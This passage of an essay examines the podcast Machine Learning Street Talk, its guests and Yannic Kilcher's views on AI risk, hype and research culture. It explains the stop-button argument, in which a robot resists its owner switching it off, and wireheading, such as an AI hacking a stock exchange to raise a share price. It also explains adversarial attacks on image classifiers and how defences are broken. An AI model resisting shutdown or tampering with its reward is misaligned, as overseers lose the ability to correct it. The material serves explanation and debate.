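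This depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, the advantage disappears. A robot that was 95% sure of its plan would stop deferring to an owner who was wrong more than 5% of the time. So the solution is least reliable when the robot is very confident, which is a problem if its confidence is mistaken. *Connor Leahy (EleutherAI/GPT-J) interview transcripts* lists a January 2021 interview in which Leahy discussed Russell's approach. Another chapter of that interview is called "It is possible to build AI that loves humans", so he was pessimistic about the default outcome but didn't think the problem was impossible.

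These calculations apply only to a robot that plans ahead and knows what the button does. A system that only reacts to its current input wouldn't behave this way. Under those assumptions the argument is sound, and it doesn't require the robot to be conscious, hostile or even very clever.

### Choosing the goal

Leahy returned a week later for episode 029. The episode's title includes "AI Alignment", but no chapter has that name. The closest chapters are a minute and a half on "wireheading and the economy" and almost eight minutes on utilitarian philosophy and what a good outcome would look like.

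Wireheading means tampering with a reward signal instead of doing the work it is supposed to measure. In his Open Source Initiative interview, Leahy gave the example of a company that tells an AI to maximise its share price. The AI might find it easier to hack the stock exchange than to improve the business. A better measure might prevent that trick, but the company would have to anticipate other ways to tamper with the measure.

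Utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, could give a machine a goal only if someone decided what counts as well-being and how to compare one person's with another's. Copying what people already want is also difficult because humans don't have a coherent utility function, as one chapter title from the 1 November episode puts it. A person might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. If they paid a euro for each swap to a drink they preferred, after three swaps they would have their original drink and three fewer euros. Philosophers call such a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and Leahy and the panel had spent six minutes on it and related questions about rationality.

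Dutch books also bear on whether the stop-button argument applies to real systems. Humans are capable enough to build AI, yet they have never become coherent enough to avoid all guaranteed losses. This counts against the argument some people make that very capable agents will avoid such losses and so come to behave as if they were maximising something.

### Özkural's objections

Özkural, the founder of Celestial Intellect Cybernetics, joined Scarfe, Duggar and Kilcher as the guest on episode 034 on 20 December. The panel spent twelve minutes on his Omega architecture, a possible design for AGI. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, he was extremely critical of Yudkowsky, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He called their views on AI safety neo-Luddism, and said that they used fear to capture research money and in effect wanted to stop people they disagreed with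 from developing AI.

This argument about motives can't show that the stop-button argument is wrong, because anyone can check the coffee robot's arithmetic without trusting Yudkowsky. Motives matter more for claims that others can't easily check, such as a researcher's feeling that AGI is ten years away. But people trying to build AGI also have an interest in how others see its dangers, so their motives matter too. Whether safety research wastes money depends on how large the risk is, and if Leahy was right, the money is probably well spent.

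On factual grounds, Özkural doubted the intelligence explosion, the hypothesized process in which AI improves itself faster and faster. Leahy thought it was near, and the last seven minutes of his 1 November episode were about it. Özkural's episode has a four-minute chapter called "Infinity Point Hypothesis". In 1985, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff used "infinity point" to mean the moment when such a process would in theory reach infinite speed.

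Suppose AI researchers that are themselves programs need four years to double their own speed. Working twice as fast, they need two years for the next doubling, then one year, then six months. The total never exceeds eight years, no matter how many times they double their speed. In practice, physical limits would stop the process before their speed became infinite, but it could still be extremely fast.

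The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research. If each doubling takes twice as much as the last, the faster researchers still need four years for each one, and after eight years they are only four times as fast. If the work grows more quickly than that, progress slows down. So someone can reasonably accept that AI can improve itself and still doubt an explosion. Whether one happens depends on how quickly the remaining improvements get harder to find, which nobody could have known in 2020.

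The stop-button problem also doesn't require an intelligence explosion. A system only has to be able to get around the people in charge of it, and it could gain that ability gradually. Slower progress would make the danger easier to manage, because developers would have more time to find faults in weaker systems. Özkural's doubt is therefore a better objection to Leahy's claim that time is short than to the claim that a badly specified goal is dangerous.

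The panel and Özkural spent much longer, over eleven minutes, on a chapter called "Fear the Basilisk!" Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment from 2010 about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help build it. The case for AI risk doesn't depend on this easily mocked idea, and rejecting it doesn't solve the stop-button problem.

### Kilcher on alignment in 2023

In November 2023, on the Super Data Science Podcast, the host Jon Krohn asked Kilcher how much of an issue alignment would be in the coming years. Kilcher said it depended on what the word meant. He was "a big fan" of alignment if it meant an assistant that understands what you want and does it with the right amount of work, without elaborate prompting. OpenAssistant had been a project of this kind, in which volunteers contributed examples of the conversations an assistant should have and the team used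 them to train open models.

The other meaning was making sure that AI has our ethics or doesn't destroy us. Kilcher said he didn't really know how to engage with that discussion, because it went into "super philosophy mode" almost at once. He made fun of talk about mesa-optimisers that improve themselves "beyond transhumanism". He granted that a model that respects human rights and uses proper language was probably better than one that doesn't, but said he didn't know beyond that.

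Kilcher had some reason to complain about the philosophy. The Leahy episode alone went from Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle about a predictor that knows what you will choose, to Ayn Rand. But the coffee robot example needs very little philosophy, and it connects the two meanings of alignment that he separated. A robot that runs over the cat to save ten seconds has misunderstood its instructions, which is a failure of the kind of alignment he liked. The main difference is how much damage the robot can do before someone corrects it.

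Later in the interview Kilcher described a case of misalignment himself. Image classifiers can pick up patterns too fine for people to notice, such as the texture of a fox's fur. An attacker can add that texture to a photograph of an aeroplane, and the classifier will label it a fox while people still see an aeroplane. He said the texture is a genuine clue in the training data, but not one we want the model to use. As long as a model's perception differs from ours, someone can exploit the difference, so the remedy is to align the two more closely. Kilcher didn't make the comparison, but this resembles the inner alignment problem from the Leahy episode, because in both cases a system does well in training by learning something its designers didn't intend.

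Kilcher had firmer opinions about who should control AI. Krohn described one camp that wants to keep powerful models proprietary so that companies can control who uses them, and another that wants to publish them so that more people can find the risks. Kilcher said that history had almost always favoured openness, and that keeping models proprietary would mostly let their owners control everyone else. He said big companies drafted and lobbied for the rules on their own products so that nobody could catch up, and that "doomers" and habitual critics of language models got attention and money from "banging the doom drum".

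Kilcher's criticism resembles Özkural's, although Özkural was worried about research budgets and Kilcher mainly about regulation and clicks. The same reply applies to both, which is that a risk may be real even if a company exaggerates it to hurt its competitors. Kilcher's point is stronger as advice about regulation, because a rule that only the largest companies can afford to follow may entrench them whether or not the danger is real.

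Leahy also helped release open models, but for narrower reasons. He told the Open Source Initiative that EleutherAI had never believed in publishing everything. He thought that publishing its language models did more good than harm because researchers could study them, and because most of the damage from GPT-3 was done once OpenAI's paper showed that such a model was possible. He would not have released a model with completely unprecedented abilities. He compared the choice to welcoming electricity but not nuclear weapons. Kilcher's historical argument works best if AI is like earlier software, where users can fix faults after release, and less well if a model could do serious harm before anyone fixed it, since nobody can recall the copies.

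Leahy also made more confident predictions than Kilcher. Around 2022, Leahy said that human-level AI was coming quite soon. When Krohn asked Kilcher where AI was heading, he said he had "absolutely no idea". He said that a perfect predictor of the next piece of text would be close to human intelligence, and perhaps beyond it for some tasks, but he didn't say whether anyone would build one.

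## How skeptical was the show, and did Kilcher share its skepticism?

An AI skeptic may doubt that deep learning understands anything, distrust the research culture around it, or doubt that AI threatens humanity. These doubts don't have to go together. Connor Leahy expected larger models to reach AGI and feared the result, while Eray Özkural wanted to build AGI and thought the fear was foolish. Someone who thinks machines understand nothing can still worry about them, because the robot in Leahy's stop-button example doesn't need to understand coffee to stop its owner from switching it off. Someone can also think the field rewards the wrong papers without doubting that its best systems work.

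Kilcher's jokes about "doomers" in 2023 show that he had little patience with people who warn of disaster, but not that he had either of the other doubts.

### Critics and optimists

Five episodes from 2021 illustrate the range of guests. The claims in the table come from the show's notes.

| Episode | Guest | Main claim | Do the notes name Kilcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 043, 19 February | Mark Bishop | Computers will never understand or feel anything | No |
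| 046, 6 March | Mark Saroufim | Machine learning research is stagnating | No |
| 049, 23 March | Tom Zahavy | Reinforcement learning could lead to AGI | No |
| 050, 4 April | Christian Szegedy | Automating mathematics is a step towards AGI | Yes |
| 057, 25 July | Melanie Mitchell | AI is harder than people think | No |

Bishop, an emeritus professor at Goldsmiths in London, had the most sweeping doubts. He builds on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook. The answers may be perfect, but the person doesn't understand them, so Searle concludes that following rules isn't enough for understanding. The usual reply is that the person and the rulebook together might understand Chinese, just as a brain understands English although no single neuron does.

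Bishop's own argument, known as "dancing with pixies", is about consciousness. Whether an object is running a program depends partly on how an observer matches its physical states to the program's steps. If the matching is flexible enough, a rock's changing states could count as the steps of any program. If running the right program were enough to produce pain, rocks would be in pain too. Bishop therefore thinks computers can't be conscious unless everything has a mind. One reply is that the rock matches only a single run of the program, whereas a computer would have behaved differently given different input.

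If these two arguments work, they rule out understanding or consciousness in the rule-based systems that Walid Saba preferred as well as in deep learning. They don't imply that a machine will fail at any particular task, so no test result could refute them. Mitchell's doubts were more practical, and new systems could prove her wrong. She pointed to self-driving cars, household robots and conversational companions, which had all taken longer than many people expected, and thought one reason was that researchers knew too little about what intelligence is.

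Zahavy, a researcher at DeepMind, thought a system could solve any task by maximising a reward. He worked on meta-gradients, which let a system adjust parts of its own learning as it learns, such as how much weight it gives to later rewards. Szegedy wanted a program that could turn ordinary mathematical writing into statements and proofs a computer can check. He thought mathematics was the best test of general reasoning.

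The table doesn't show that Kilcher preferred optimists. Of the four episodes that don't name him, only the Mitchell interview, *Why AI is harder than we think*, lists a full panel. He also helped interview Saba and Gary Marcus in November 2020. On that year's Christmas episode, two months before Bishop came on the show, Kilcher and the other hosts spent eight minutes on Bishop's paper, right after discussing a DeepMind paper in which neural networks outperformed systems that combine networks with symbolic rules.

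The guest list was fairly balanced, and the show's skepticism came more from the topics the hosts chose and what they said around the interviews. Critics of deep learning often returned, and by March 2022 Saba had taken part in five episodes and Marcus in three. But Leahy, who favoured scaling, had also taken part in five, two of them as a panelist questioning someone else. Many other guests, such as Mathilde Caron, built deep-learning systems for a living.

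### Doubts about research culture

In his article *Machine Learning: The Great Stagnation*, Saroufim had criticized "SOTA-chasing", in which researchers aim for a slightly better score than the state of the art on a standard test. He had also criticized "graduate student descent", in which students try one variation after another until the score improves, often without knowing why. The term is a pun on gradient descent, the usual method of training a network.

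Chance makes this worse. Suppose 20 teams each test a new model on 1,000 images, and every model has a true accuracy of 90%. If their errors are independent, the best score will be nearly 92% on average. The winning team can report a record score with a model that is no better than the other 19.

Even with bad incentives, a lab chasing scores may make something that works, especially if the gain is much too large to be luck. Saroufim and the panel spent over seven minutes on a chapter that begins "GPT3 was sota chasing but it seemed really... 'good'?"

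Kilcher was on the panel for several conversations of this kind. In October 2020 he, Scarfe and Sayak Paul interviewed Sara Hooker of Google about the "hardware lottery", her name for the way ideas succeed because they suit the available hardware and software. Many of the main ideas behind neural networks, for example, existed by the 1980s, but the networks took off only once researchers could train them on graphics chips designed largely for video games. In January 2021 he was on the panel when the language researcher Lena Voita discussed explaining models instead of chasing scores, and where the field was going wrong.

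The hosts also covered the field's politics for a time. As a guest in February 2021, Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor, criticised "cancel culture" and the social impact statements that a leading conference required with papers. When he returned a year later, MLST announced in the notes that it would no longer discuss politics because it was too divisive, though the show still described itself with the phrase "diversity of thought".

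### Commentary around the interviews

The hosts often added long introductions, and sometimes postscripts, discussing the interview without the guest. In the Özkural episode, the main show starts after more than 48 minutes, following a teaser with "added nuggets and commentary". The interview with Kenneth Stanley starts after 75 minutes, and the introduction includes a disclaimer about the show's structure. In the Karl Friston episode, the hosts share their reactions to the conversation in a chapter called "How did we feel talking to friston?", which comes five minutes before Friston joins.

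This format was useful because the hosts could explain difficult material, correct mistakes and raise points that nobody had thought of during the recording. Friston's theory of the brain is highly mathematical, for example, so they spent about 12 minutes on its main equations to help listeners follow him. Some additions weren't about the guest. After an interview with Christoph Molnar on interpretable machine learning, Scarfe added a postscript on how badly companies organise work on interpretability, security and ethics.

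The extra time becomes unfair when the hosts use it to argue. If they raised a new objection to Özkural in those 48 minutes, he couldn't answer it, and listeners heard it before they heard his case. A postscript is a little fairer because the guest has spoken first. The best remedy is to put the objection to the guest. Several guests, including Saba, Marcus, Friston and Stanley, got another chance when they returned.

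### Adversarial examples

Kilcher opened Machine Learning Street Talk's *Adversarial Examples* (2021) with a four-minute introduction, and Scarfe followed with a five-minute one. The main conversation began eleven and a half minutes into the 96-minute episode. The guests were Nicholas Carlini of Google Brain, Wieland Brendel of the University of Tübingen, and Florian Tramèr, then a doctoral student at Stanford.

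An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a machine gets it wrong. In *On the (In-)Security of Machine Learning*, Carlini (2018) showed pictures of dogs that a classifier labelled as guacamole with 99.99% confidence.

A simplified classifier shows how such small changes can matter so much. Suppose it multiplies every number in an image by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "guacamole" if the total is high enough. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains n = 150,528 numbers. Let every weight have size w, and let the attacker raise or lower each number by ε. If the attacker chooses the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the total typically moves by about √n × wε. If every change raises the total, it moves by n × wε, which is √n, or about 388, times as much. Real networks are more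 complicated, but an attacker who has a copy of one can calculate whether to raise or lower each number.

The explanation favoured in the episode notes comes from a 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. The researchers altered pictures so that a network would mistake, for instance, a dog for a cat, and labelled the altered dogs as cats. They then trained a new network on such mislabelled pictures, and it could recognise unaltered cats. The alterations must therefore have contained real clues about cats that people can't see. Kilcher went through the experiments and some criticisms of the paper in a video of the same name on his own channel. His remarks about fox fur in 2023 follow the same explanation.

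One chapter of the episode is called "Defenses are easily broken", and the guests had recently published strong evidence for this. According to a talk by Carlini (2021), the three guests and Aleksander Madry of MIT tested 13 defences that had appeared at leading conferences between 2018 and 2020. They broke all 13, reducing the defended models' accuracy under attack to roughly 0%.

Defences can look much stronger than they are. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value before classifying an image. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the standard calculation doesn't show the attacker which way to change it. The attack fails, and the developer reports success. But an attacker who knows about the rounding can ignore it when calculating the direction, then make changes large enough to survive it. The defence only hid the vulnerability from one kind of attack. Training the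 network on adversarial examples has held up better, as has proving that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. Both usually make the network somewhat less accurate on ordinary images.

The longest chapter, "Self deception in academia", runs over 21 minutes. Developers who test their own defence have little reason to keep attacking it once the results look good. This complaint is better supported than most about research culture, because other researchers can rerun the attack and check whether the defence holds.

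Kilcher, Scarfe and the guests also spent nine minutes on "Whats the harm really though" and on which security risks matter in practice. An attack matters most when someone has a motive, controls the input and has no easier method. A vandal who wants cars to miss a stop sign can remove it, so carefully designed stickers add little. Ad blockers that recognise ads by their appearance are more exposed. Tramèr had studied this problem in a paper linked in the episode description. Advertisers are paid to get past the blocker, choose every pixel of their ads, and can test them first on their own copy of the blocker. Deepfake detectors have a similar problem, because whoever makes the fake image can keep altering it until the detector accepts it.

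The panel returned to the question that spring. In March, Scarfe and the security expert Andy Smith discussed threat modelling, the practice of working out who might attack a system and how. Hadi Salman of MIT came on in May, with Kilcher on the panel. According to one chapter title from that episode, ordinary changes in the data are a bigger problem than adversarial examples. Fog, for example, can confuse a car's camera without any attacker. Salman had also used the weakness behind adversarial examples to design patterns that make objects easier for a network to recognise. In the Future of Life Institute's *Defeating AI Defenses* (2025), Carlini was still discussing how difficult adversarial attacks are to stop.

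### Hype and its critics

In its earliest surviving description, which names Kilcher first, Machine Learning Street Talk promised a technical podcast with interviews about research papers and did not mention hype. By June 2022 it was promising to cover the main ideas in AI while "avoiding hype where possible". Its latest description offers them "with the hype surgically removed", though it also promotes the show's own approach as "unrivalled" in scope and rigour.

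The episode notes could also be enthusiastic. They say that François Chollet has a clarity of thought the writer has never seen in anyone else, and the notes to Zahavy's episode begin with "The race is on". Sometimes they overstated the skeptical case. The notes to Yasaman Razeghi's episode attribute language models' success at reasoning tasks to memorisation alone, while *Machine Learning ‘Street Talk’ Podcast Features Reality Check*, a news item from her university, UC Irvine, says more cautiously that the models had "maybe" memorised the data.

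Published criticism of the show comes mainly from listeners, and most of it dates from after Kilcher's time. On the podcast directory Rephonic, one reviewer complains that "The host is just against LLMs" (large language models). In May 2024 a reviewer on the podcast site Chartable accused a guest of "anti-AI denialism". Another complaint on Chartable is that the host invites people who can't debate, such as a guest named Connor, presumably Leahy. Others were happy with the balance, including a listener who built deep-learning models and had often seen them fall short. In May 2022 that listener thanked the hosts for the time they gave to symbolic systems.

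The hosts don't seem to have answered these reviews publicly. The guest list from 2020 to early 2022 is reasonable evidence against the charge of one-sidedness in that period, but it doesn't address another common complaint, that later episodes felt like advertisements. Weights & Biases began sponsoring the show by January 2022, and that June the hosts interviewed its chief executive, stating in the notes that the company hadn't paid for the interview. A December 2025 episode with the data company Prolific has "SPONSORED" in its title. Listeners can be more careful when they know about a sponsorship, but a host may still go easier on a sponsor than on an academic guest.

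The skepticism in the notes is probably Scarfe's more than Kilcher's. Scarfe wrote at least some of them, since they use phrases like "Yannic Lightspeed Kilcher and I" and "myself, Dr. Tim Scarfe". He also doubted the danger from AI. According to Machine Learning Street Talk, after a 2023 public debate on whether AI threatens human existence, he and the writer David Foster called the panelists' arguments largely speculative and said Max Tegmark had given no credible mechanism for extinction. Their objection is fair against a confident prediction of disaster, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the risk, because a beginner can expect to lose to a chess champion without knowing how.

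Kilcher also dismissed such warnings, but he seems to have expected more from language models than the harshest critics on the show did. His view that a perfect predictor of text would be close to human intelligence is hard to reconcile with Saba's claim that the information needed for understanding isn't in the text.
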